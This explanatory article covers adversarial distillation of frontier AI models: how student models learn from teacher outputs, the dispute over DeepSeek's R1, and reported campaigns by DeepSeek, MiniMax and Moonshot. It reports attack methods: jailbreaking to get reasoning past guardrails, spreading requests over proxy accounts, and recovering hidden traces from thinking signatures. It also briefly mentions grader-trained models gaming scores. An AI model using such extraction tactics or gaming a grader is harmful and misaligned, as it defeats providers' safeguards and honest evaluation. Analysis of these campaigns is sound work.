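# Adversarial distillation of reasoning from frontier AI models

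## How distillation works and when it becomes adversarial

Distillation is a method of training one artificial intelligence (AI) model, called the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, called the teacher. AI companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models. Companies and officials call it adversarial distillation (some say illicit or malicious) when someone does it covertly, at large scale and without permission from the teacher's owner.

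Copiers usually target frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time, and value their step-by-step reasoning most. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of copying its Claude models on an industrial scale. According to CyberScoop, three US security agencies later wrote in a joint advisory that such campaigns "form the core" of Chinese companies' AI development strategy. Judging these claims requires knowing what a student model can learn from another model's text.

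A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three-quarters of an English word. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine those probabilities, and there are often many billions of them. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of error called the loss.

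Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example texts by raising the probability it gives to each next token. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a scorer rates them (for example, a program that compares the final number with the known answer), and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Laboratories rely heavily on reinforcement learning to get models to write good reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that comes before an answer, also called the chain of thought. Distillation teaches the same skill through supervised fine-tuning on traces from a model that already writes them well.

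### From probabilities to plain text

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) described distillation under that name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana. They observed that people tend to identify a network's knowledge with its weights, which makes it hard to see how that knowledge could move to a network with a different architecture. They proposed treating the knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which any other network can learn by training on the first network's outputs.

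The useful part of the output includes the wrong answers. An image classifier that sees a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but that probability is still many times larger than the one it gives "carrot". Ratios like these carry information about how the teacher generalises, and a bare label ("BMW") throws them away. Because the small probabilities are often too close to zero to affect the loss, Hinton and his co-authors flattened them with a temperature T. If z_i is the network's raw score for option i, its probability becomes

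q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At temperature T = 1, the teacher produces its ordinary probabilities. If it assigns three options probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at T = 1, those become about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 at T = 2. The student trains at the same raised temperature and runs at T = 1 once trained.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tests distillation on handwritten digits. A large network, the teacher, made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one, the student, made 146 when trained in the normal way. The student made 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's probabilities. In another experiment, every 3 was removed from the student's training images. After one number in the student, its bias against answering "3", was corrected, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3"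 for images of other digits.

For a language model, the options are tokens. If q is the teacher's probability distribution over tokens and p is the student's, the student minimises the cross-entropy −Σ q(k) ln p(k), summed over every token k in the vocabulary. This is equivalent to minimising the divergence Σ q(k) ln(q(k)/p(k)), because the two differ only by a term that depends on the teacher alone.

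Suppose that at some point in a text the teacher gives three candidate tokens 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The divergence is

0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.392 − 0.139 − 0.069 ≈ 0.18 nats

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. Training on this loss raises the student's probability for the first token and lowers it for the other two, and it stops changing them when they equal the teacher's probabilities.

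Someone who buys text from the teacher sees only one sampled token, not the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If it is the first token, the loss is −ln 0.4, about 0.92, and the training step pushes the student towards certainty about that token, although the teacher would pick a different one three times in ten. This error averages out over many samples. The average loss is 0.7 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 1.61, or about 0.99, which equals the cross-entropy with the teacher's full set of probabilities. Text therefore provides the same training signal on average, but with more noise, which a buyer can offset by buying more samples.

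Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, developed a way to train a machine translation student on a teacher's complete output sentences. Ideally, the student would match the teacher's probabilities over all possible sentences, but there are exponentially many, too many to sum over. Kim and Rush instead used one translation per source text, the best one found by searching the teacher's likely outputs. Their method is to train a teacher, have it translate the training set, and then train the student on those translations as if they were ordinary data.

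In translation from English to German, students trained on whole sentences generated by the teacher did better than students trained to match the teacher's probabilities word by word. On Thai to English they did about as well. This worked even though a single sentence captures little of the teacher's distribution. For German to English, the one sentence found by a simple search held on average 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. The best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss of quality. Selling only text and withholding the probabilities therefore protects a provider less than one might expect. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning on the teacher's generated text as common practice.

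### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1, includes a few training samples. In one, the problem is to find the only positive integer n for which S_n, the minimum of a certain sum, is an integer. In the trace, the model treats each term of the sum as the hypotenuse of a right triangle, uses calculus to find the minimum, and gets S_n = √(n⁴ + 289). It then writes that this seems too simple and rechecks its steps. Finally, it factors 289, finds n = 12, and substitutes 12 into the formula to confirm that the root is 145.

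Training on a reasoning trace gives the student a correction at every token, rather than only at the one or two tokens of a final answer such as "12". The mathematics samples in DeepSeek's set averaged 6,094 tokens. Many of these tokens are routine algebra that the student would have written anyway, so their loss is near zero. The valuable tokens are those where the model turns to another method or starts checking a result. DeepSeek's researchers note that human-written solutions often leave out such steps, and they consider this a drawback of training on human examples.

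A right-or-wrong score is thinner still. It carries at most one bit, or 0.69 nats, for a whole attempt. In the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used, the model writes a group of 16 attempts at each question, and attempt i with reward r_i gets the weight

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in an attempt gets the same score, so the score doesn't show which of several thousand tokens made the attempt succeed or fail. If all 16 attempts at a question fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. This happens often when a weak model is trained on hard problems. A trace from a stronger model gives it a worked solution it could not have found itself.

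### DeepSeek's open demonstration

The best public evidence for how well this works comes from an authorised case. In January 2025 DeepSeek distilled its own R1 into six smaller models and published them all. To make the data, its researchers had a partly trained version of R1 write several solutions to each problem, kept the correct ones, and threw out those that mixed languages or were hard to read. That left about 600,000 reasoning samples. They added about 200,000 samples on writing, factual questions and other tasks, for a total of 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens, or roughly 4.3 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, making two or three passes through the data and using no reinforcement learning.

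The scores below, all from *DeepSeek-R1*, are the percentage of questions a model gets right on a single try. AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, MATH-500 is an easier set of mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. The number in a student model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
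|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests but scored well below it on the science questions. A plausible explanation is that the student learned a method of reasoning from the traces but is too small to store the facts that the science questions require.

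The second-to-last row shows the most quoted comparison. DeepSeek's researchers trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no teacher. It scored 47.0 on AIME, while the distilled version scored 72.6. They concluded that small models do better when they learn from a large one, but added that progress beyond the current frontier may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

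That gap partly reflected the state of reinforcement learning in early 2025. Two months later *DAPO* (2025), a paper on an open reinforcement learning system, reported 50 on the same test, compared with DeepSeek's 47, from the same base model in half the training steps. That was still far below the distilled model's 72.6. Combining the two methods produced a higher score than either alone. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview, which was made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's distilled 32B student. It scored 79.7, level with R1 itself.

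Working at Oxford with much smaller models, Javaheri and colleagues found the opposite of DeepSeek's result, with reinforcement learning alone beating distillation alone in almost all their tests. Their teacher model usually had 14 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's had 671 billion, which may explain much of the disagreement. Both groups agree that distillation followed by reinforcement learning works best. The Oxford group's explanation is that distillation makes a student more likely to get a problem right at least once in many tries, and reinforcement learning needs those occasional successes because it can only strengthen what the model already sometimes does. A student's score straight after distillation therefore understates how much the copied text helps a laboratory that continues training.

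DeepSeek reports that the reinforcement learning run that first produced long reasoning cost about $202,000, while creating the fine-tuning data cost about $10,000. Both figures assume a rental price of $2 per hour for each chip and exclude the cost of the base model. Once a model can reason, generating traces is cheap, and a copier who obtains them avoids the larger expense of the reinforcement learning.

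### Answers, traces and grades

Anyone copying someone else's model through its API (the interface for customers' software) can take three things from it.

A model's answers are the easiest training data to get, because the provider sells them. An answer can include a complete proof, a working program, or a record of which tools an AI agent called and in what order. Someone copying the model pairs each answer with its request and fine-tunes another model on the pairs.

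Reasoning traces are more valuable, for the reasons above, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) treats them as a prime target. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so its account comes from the companies that own the teacher models. The brief describes two ways to extract traces. One is to give the model hard scientific or visual problems, instruct it to spell out every step, and store each problem with its answer and reasoning. The other is to submit a draft chain of thought and ask the model to criticise and improve it, which exposes how the stronger model would have organised the work.

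When the teacher supplies grades, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it, so the student does not imitate the teacher's sentences. Suppose a student writes four essays on one question and the teacher scores them 9, 6, 5 and 4. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation about 1.87, so DeepSeek's formula for A_i, given above, yields weights of about 1.6, 0, −0.5 and −1.1. Training then makes the first essay more likely and the last two less likely. Grades are most useful where no program can check the answer, and DeepSeek's researchers name writing as a task for which a reliable reward is hard to build. They also note that a student trained for long against a model's judgement tends to find ways to raise its score without improving the work. Anthropic reports finding grading requests of this kind in the traffic it attributes to DeepSeek.

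The three methods overlap in practice. For example, a copier can ask the grader to explain its marks in full, then train on the reasoning in the explanation. The Frontier Model Forum lists this as a separate method. It also describes a variant in which the copier trains a third model to distinguish the teacher's responses from the student's, then trains the student until the third model can no longer tell them apart.

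Providers have responded mainly by hiding the full traces. Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini instead return the complete answer with a reasoning summary, a short account of the main steps. Javaheri and colleagues describe the summary as a compromise that gives customers some view of how the model reached its result but gives a copier far less text to imitate. A summary that includes the decisive step but omits the false starts and the checking leaves out much of what a student model could learn from the full trace.

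A provider that shows only a summary of the model's reasoning still has to give the answer in full. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs all of it, so a copier who asks for the same proof gets all of it too. Copiers can also try to rebuild the missing reasoning from the summary and the answer, and experiments have since measured how well this works.

### Three definitions

Permitted and forbidden distillation use the same loss function and mostly the same requests. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. A single such request is ordinary, but Anthropic considers tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts an attack. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that every method on its list has harmless uses. Any definition of adversarial distillation therefore has to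 rely on facts outside the exchange, and the three most influential definitions rely on different facts.

The Forum's brief treats distillation as authorised when it happens inside a company or under a permissive licence for an open model. Adversarial distillation, it says, "often involves covert or indirect access" and often breaks the developer's terms of use. Because the brief qualifies both claims with "often", it describes typical cases and leaves open whether distillation is adversarial when the copier acts openly or never agreed to any terms.

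The White House also treats scale as part of what makes distillation adversarial. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed a memorandum about "unauthorized, industrial-scale distillation", as quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The campaigns he was referring to used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaking, meaning prompts that get a model to break its own rules, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. In a July post reported in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios wrote that legitimate distillation plays a vital role in open innovation, but that "large-scale, covert industrial distillation aimed at stealing proprietary U.S. technology" is unacceptable. This second wording adds secrecy and purpose to the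 criteria. Neither wording covers a graduate student who fine-tunes a small model on a few thousand chatbot answers, even if the provider's terms forbid it.

Anthropic defines distillation as training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one, and calls it a legitimate and widely used method. It separates legitimate from illicit use by who gains, and says the use is illicit when competitors take capabilities from other laboratories in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them. It cites breaches of its terms of service and of its ban on commercial access from China. Anthropic owns the model being copied and also wrote the rules that make the copying illicit. This is normal for a contract, but it gives one party to the dispute a good deal of control over what counts as illicit.

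### Hard cases

None of the three definitions treats a firm's distillation of its own model as adversarial, as with DeepSeek's six student models. The case is harder when a laboratory builds a model by covert copying and then releases the weights under a permissive licence. Anyone who distils that model has a licence to do so, and under the Forum's wording the second distillation is authorised even though the first was covert. Just Security describes such a chain of distillation among Chinese developers as hard to reach with sanctions on named companies.

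A student can also pick up another model's output from the open web. DeepSeek's researchers write that the crawled pages behind R1's base model contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. They say they did not include such text on purpose. If so, text from a stronger model reached a weaker one and may well have improved it, but no one opened a false account or ran a campaign. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) describes distillation as prompting the target model for outputs to train on, which excludes a web crawl. The Forum's looser wording, training on another model's outputs, includes it, though such a crawl is hardly adversarial. Both routes can leave the same traces in the student. A model that phrases things like ChatGPT, or even calls itself ChatGPT, may have learned this from a covert campaign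 or from a public forum. Evidence from the student alone seldom shows which, so the stronger accusations rely on account records.

Buying transcripts from a reseller is harder to classify, because the reseller, not the laboratory, opened the accounts and accepted the terms of use. A strict reading of "violating the terms" would therefore exclude the buyer. The Forum's phrase "indirect access" seems intended for this situation, and the White House's "unauthorized" covers it too, since the owner gave no permission to anyone in the chain. Anthropic's announcement covers a related case, in which laboratories send their own prompts through resellers' accounts. When a laboratory instead buys other customers' conversations, the prompts came from ordinary users with ordinary purposes, so the repetitive pattern that Anthropic treats as the hallmark of an attack would be missing. If anything makes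 the purchase adversarial, it is that the buyer knew where the text came from and knew that the owner had forbidden the use, though an outsider can rarely prove either.

Distillation differs from theft of a model's weights, although people call both "stealing" a model. A thief who copies the weights doesn't need to train a new model. In Hinton's terms, distillation copies the mapping from inputs to outputs imperfectly and in part, while theft of the parameters gives the thief the whole mapping, including every probability and hidden trace. The Forum's main worry about distillation is that a student acquires the teacher's abilities without its safety training. Stolen weights retain that training, though the thief can weaken it by further fine-tuning, but they come without the filters and account checks that run on the owner's servers. A company protects its weights by keeping intruders out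 of its computers, but this doesn't prevent distillation, which uses only what the model sends to customers.

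## DeepSeek and the dispute over R1

The public dispute over adversarial distillation began with DeepSeek. The company released V3, a general-purpose model, in late December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, on 20 January 2025. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), R1 performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, and V3 had apparently cost $5.6 million to train, a fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. OpenAI had released the first version of o1 only four months before R1 and kept its reasoning traces hidden. DeepSeek had either worked out how to train such a model itself or found a way to learn from someone else's.

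### OpenAI's first accusation

On 29 January 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. OpenAI declined to give details, according to investingLive's *OpenAI says it has evidence China's DeepSeek used its model* (2025). In a public statement quoted in Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025), the company said it knew that Chinese groups were trying to replicate US models, and that it was "aware of and reviewing" signs of this. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, went further, claiming that OpenAI had evidence that DeepSeek had used distillation to build its rival model, according to Nolan's *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (2025).

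The House Select Committee on China gave more detail in a report released in April and announced in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025). According to a summary by the law firm Mintz (2025), the committee thought it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used distillation, and leading US companies told the committee they had "high confidence" of this. CyberScoop reports an industry allegation that DeepSeek employees used aliases and international banking channels to buy "dozens" of accounts. It also quotes an unnamed OpenAI executive telling the committee that the employees had got around the models' guardrails to extract reasoning outputs. Claims Journal (2025) reports that OpenAI also claimed DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to grade responses.

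The allegation about reasoning outputs matters most for R1, because o1's hidden traces would have helped most in building it. But the executive's statement leaves out how many traces DeepSeek obtained, when, and from which model. And the committee relied on testimony from DeepSeek's competitors.

### DeepSeek's answer in *Nature*

In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, with a long supplement and DeepSeek's exchanges with the referees. In those exchanges, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In the supplement, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), DeepSeek says that it trained the base model, V3-Base, only on ordinary web pages and e-books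 and added no synthetic data, and that any OpenAI answers in the training data therefore came from the crawled pages.

This denial is narrow. The statement about synthetic data covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text, and not fine-tuning. The statement to the referees covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI. It leaves open whether DeepSeek used Claude or Gemini, whether it copied other kinds of text, and whether it used a foreign model as a grader, which OpenAI had alleged five months earlier.

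The referees could test the released model and judge whether the method made sense, but DeepSeek did not publish the training data. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that he could not be certain R1 had learned nothing from OpenAI's outputs. He thought replications by other laboratories showed that DeepSeek's method probably worked without those outputs. Another referee, Subbarao Kambhampati, said that by submitting to peer review DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", as quoted in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*.

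### What reinforcement learning explains

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base, without any example traces to imitate. This procedure does not require a stronger model. According to the supplement, the reinforcement learning on reasoning used 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. A program marked the mathematics answers right or wrong, and DeepSeek left out proofs because it had no reliable way to check them. For programming problems, it ran the code against test cases that an older DeepSeek model had helped to write.

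*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. The finished R1 scored 79.8%. If DeepSeek's account is accurate, reinforcement learning explains almost all of R1's mathematical ability, and the later stages added about two points.

The later training stages mostly made the model more pleasant to use. R1-Zero mixed languages and tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek selected correct, readable solutions that R1-Zero had written to several thousand problems, then used V3 to tidy the text and translate stray passages into the language of the question. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a conversational style, and these served as examples for rewriting more. The finished R1 writes "I" and works through problems conversationally because DeepSeek trained it to. R1 sounds like a US chatbot because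 of this style, which DeepSeek says it designed for its users.

DeepSeek acknowledges that the mathematics and programming text used to train V3-Base contained a significant volume of reasoning. Some of that text may have come from OpenAI's models, and a sceptic could object that it gave the base model a head start. DeepSeek's researchers tested this objection by applying reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model Alibaba released in August 2024. The first version of o1 came out a month later, so the model's training data could not have contained o1's output. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it beat both Alibaba's own fine-tuned version and GPT-4o on AIME. The open DAPO system is further evidence that the method works outside DeepSeek.

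DeepSeek has documented R1's roughly 200,000 general fine-tuning samples less fully. It took some of them from the set it had used for V3, which had learned to reason from an earlier, unreleased model in the R1 series, according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek then used V3 to help prepare the data for the final R1. It has published far less about the early model. If that model's training data included text from a US model, both V3 and the final R1 could have inherited something from that US model.

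DeepSeek also says in a separate disclosure that it obtains proprietary datasets from outside providers under signed agreements. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which quotes that disclosure, gives the company zero for explaining how it acquired its data. Those datasets could contain a US model's answers even if DeepSeek did not ask for them.

### The accusations of February 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the House committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on US laboratories' work. According to Bloomberg's account in the Taipei Times (2026), the aim was to train the next generation of R1. OpenAI said it had observed accounts linked to DeepSeek employees reaching its models through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests. It also said, as quoted by The News, that employees had written code to automatically collect outputs for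 distillation. DeepSeek and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

The memo's accusation was more specific than the one of January 2025. If OpenAI is right about the code, ordinary chatbot use by curious engineers no longer explains the traffic. But the memo describes only how DeepSeek's employees used OpenAI's service, and OpenAI could not see what happened to the text afterwards.

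Anthropic followed on 23 February with a report of more than 150,000 exchanges between DeepSeek and Claude. It describes groups of accounts with identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic interprets this as load balancing, which means spreading requests over many accounts so that more get through and no single account stands out.

Anthropic reports that DeepSeek sent Claude three kinds of request. In the first, DeepSeek gave Claude a finished response and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind it and write that out step by step. The result is a reconstruction, not Claude's hidden trace, and may lack the false starts of real reasoning. It is still usable as training data, and a copier who has already checked the answer knows that the reasoning leads to a correct one. In the second, Claude graded answers against a rubric, which gave DeepSeek a reward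 signal for reinforcement learning. The third kind asked for "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents, party leaders or authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from these topics. This would help a model comply with Chinese censorship but would hardly make it more capable.

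Anthropic attributed the three campaigns in its announcement to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax "with high confidence". It relied on IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It says it traced the DeepSeek metadata to specific researchers at the laboratory, but it did not publish the records, so outsiders cannot check the match. Just Security treats OpenAI's memo as corroboration, which is reasonable because the two companies were watching different systems. However, their accounts are not fully independent, because Anthropic shares technical indicators with other laboratories.

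### How much could the exchanges have taught?

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the 150,000 samples from the DeepSeek campaign barely amount to a substantial experiment and would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next large model. He suspects that a small team ran the campaign without most of the company knowing. He adds that large-scale reinforcement learning requires a model to learn from its own attempts, so text from another model cannot replace most of that work.

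CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reaches a more alarming conclusion by counting tokens. It compares Lambert's estimate of 150 to 400 billion tokens for the campaigns that Anthropic reported with the research group Epoch AI's estimate of 6.4 billion for R1's fine-tuning data. CNAS writes that even if the extracted text were divided among the three laboratories, each share would exceed R1's dataset by orders of magnitude. That does not hold for DeepSeek, which accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. At Lambert's assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, its share would be 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, less than the 4.3 billion implied by DeepSeek's own description of the dataset. The true figure may be lower still, because grading an answer takes fewer tokens than a long programming session.

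A few billion well-chosen tokens could still have had more than a "negligible" effect if DeepSeek used them for something its own models did badly. Measuring the effect would mean training the same model twice, once with the copied data and once without. CNAS points out that outside analysts don't have the relevant version of DeepSeek's base model, its private training data, or the full set of copied text. The runs would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

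Lambert's argument from small numbers does not apply to DeepSeek's later activity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes more than 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July 2026. That is an average of about 860,000 a day, more than five times the total Anthropic had reported in February.

Anthropic says part of this traffic came from DeepSeek's own customers. DeepSeek's system looked for text in incoming requests that identified coding tools such as Claude Code or OpenCode. It then passed some of those requests to Claude Opus without telling the users, and collected the exchanges for training.

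DeepSeek also tried to obtain the hidden traces themselves. Instead of its raw reasoning, Claude returns a "thinking signature", a reference that Anthropic's system uses to look up the trace when the conversation continues. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek saved the signature, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text. If so, DeepSeek was now obtaining actual traces, whereas the requests described in February had produced reconstructions. This cannot have shaped the original R1, which was already eighteen months old by then.

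### The advisory's list of teachers

The US government made the strongest claim about R1 in a joint NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026). The agencies write that DeepSeek has run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to generate training data for its models, including R1. They name twelve US models that they say DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but do not publish the evidence that connects those models to the training.

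The models' release dates do not fit the original R1 and V3. The table lists ten of the twelve models, each with the first DeepSeek release that could realistically have used it.

| US model | Released | DeepSeek release that could have used it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3 (December 2024) |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3 (December 2024) |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324 (March 2025) |
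| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 | R1-0528 (May 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1-Terminus (September 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025) |

OpenAI never sold a model under either of the other two names, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". The agencies may mean GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, or the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. At most three of the twelve models therefore existed when DeepSeek released R1. The agencies also say the distillation ended in "mid-2025", but Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after that, so either the dates or the list must be wrong.

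The list makes more sense if "R1" and "V3" refer to families of models. DeepSeek kept the V3 name for a series of updates that ran until December 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have contributed only to the last of them. R1 had one major update, in May 2025. Soon afterwards, some AI developers claimed that DeepSeek had trained the updated model on Gemini's outputs, which the dates allow, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). Gemini would also have been a convenient teacher because Google at first showed users the model's full reasoning traces. Google later hid them, probably for fear of distillation, as Lambert notes in Interconnects.

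Read this way, the advisory lends little support to the claim that copying produced the original R1. The possible teachers for that model are GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini, none of which wrote long reasoning traces like R1's. OpenAI's o1, the obvious source for such traces, is not on the list. The skills that the agencies say DeepSeek extracted include legal work, question answering, agentic functions and several kinds of writing, but not mathematics, for which R1 was best known. These skills are closer to the 200,000 general samples whose origin DeepSeek documents least. Copying from GPT-4o could have improved R1's writing, but it would not explain how R1 learned to solve competition problems.

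### The $5.6 million

The agencies also call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it omits the true cost of data obtained through distillation. The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* and applies to V3. DeepSeek multiplied the hours its Nvidia H800 chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour:

(2,664,000 + 119,000 + 5,000) hours × $2 = $5.576 million

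The first number covers pre-training, the second covers training the model to handle longer texts, and the third covers post-training, which includes fine-tuning. DeepSeek later reported that R1 took about 147,000 further chip-hours, which cost about $294,000.

The hours are believable. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which gives

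6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This averages about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip over the pre-training hours, roughly a third of the H800's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic and ordinary for a large training run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a different method and predicts 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported.

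Copied data would have changed this $5.6 million very little. Pre-training accounts for about 96% of it, and fine-tuning on someone else's answers does not make pre-training cheaper. If DeepSeek had bought all 4.3 billion tokens of R1's fine-tuning data from o1 at OpenAI's list price of $60 per million, it would have paid about $260,000, less than 5% of the total. Allowing for several discarded attempts per problem would raise that to perhaps $1 million. The agencies may instead mean what it would have cost DeepSeek to develop the same abilities itself. That could be much higher, but they give no estimate.

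The figure misled people, mainly because they compared it with US companies' entire budgets. DeepSeek states in the same report that the figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. Because of these omissions, $5.6 million would be a poor measure of V3's development cost even if DeepSeek had never sent a request to an American model.

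## MiniMax and Moonshot: copying coding and agent skills

In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax and more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. DeepSeek, the best-known company in the announcement, sent the least traffic. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly wanted Claude's ability to write software and to work as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a file editor, a web browser or a command line. They focused less on the competition mathematics that had made DeepSeek's R1 famous.

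### Why agents became the target

By early 2026, a laboratory did not particularly need Claude to improve its model's mathematics. It could use reinforcement learning without a teacher model, and Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects that plenty of models could serve as teachers. For agent work, however, Lambert thought no other model quite matched Claude Opus 4.6, though he expected its lead to shrink within months.

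Small weaknesses also matter more in long tasks. If an agent takes the right step 98% of the time and can never recover from a mistake, it completes a 50-step task only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). At 99% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. Real agents do recover from some mistakes, and a weaker model can learn to do this from a stronger model's transcripts.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent why a calendar program crashes on 29 February. The training example starts with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions describing the tools and how to call them, followed by the programmer's request. The model then repeatedly writes some reasoning and a tool call, such as a search for the function that handles dates, and the computer returns the result. The model opens a file, changes a line and runs the project's tests. Two fail, so it tries something else. Its last message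 reports what it changed. In fine-tuning, laboratories normally compute the loss only on the tokens the model wrote, because the student has to learn to use a computer, not to predict its output.

Reinforcement learning requires not just transcripts but an environment with a working copy of the project, the tools, and a test that decides whether the agent succeeded. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that getting prompts is now often the hardest part of preparing data, especially prompts that come with carefully designed environments. According to Anthropic, distillers sometimes use Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning rather than answers to imitate.

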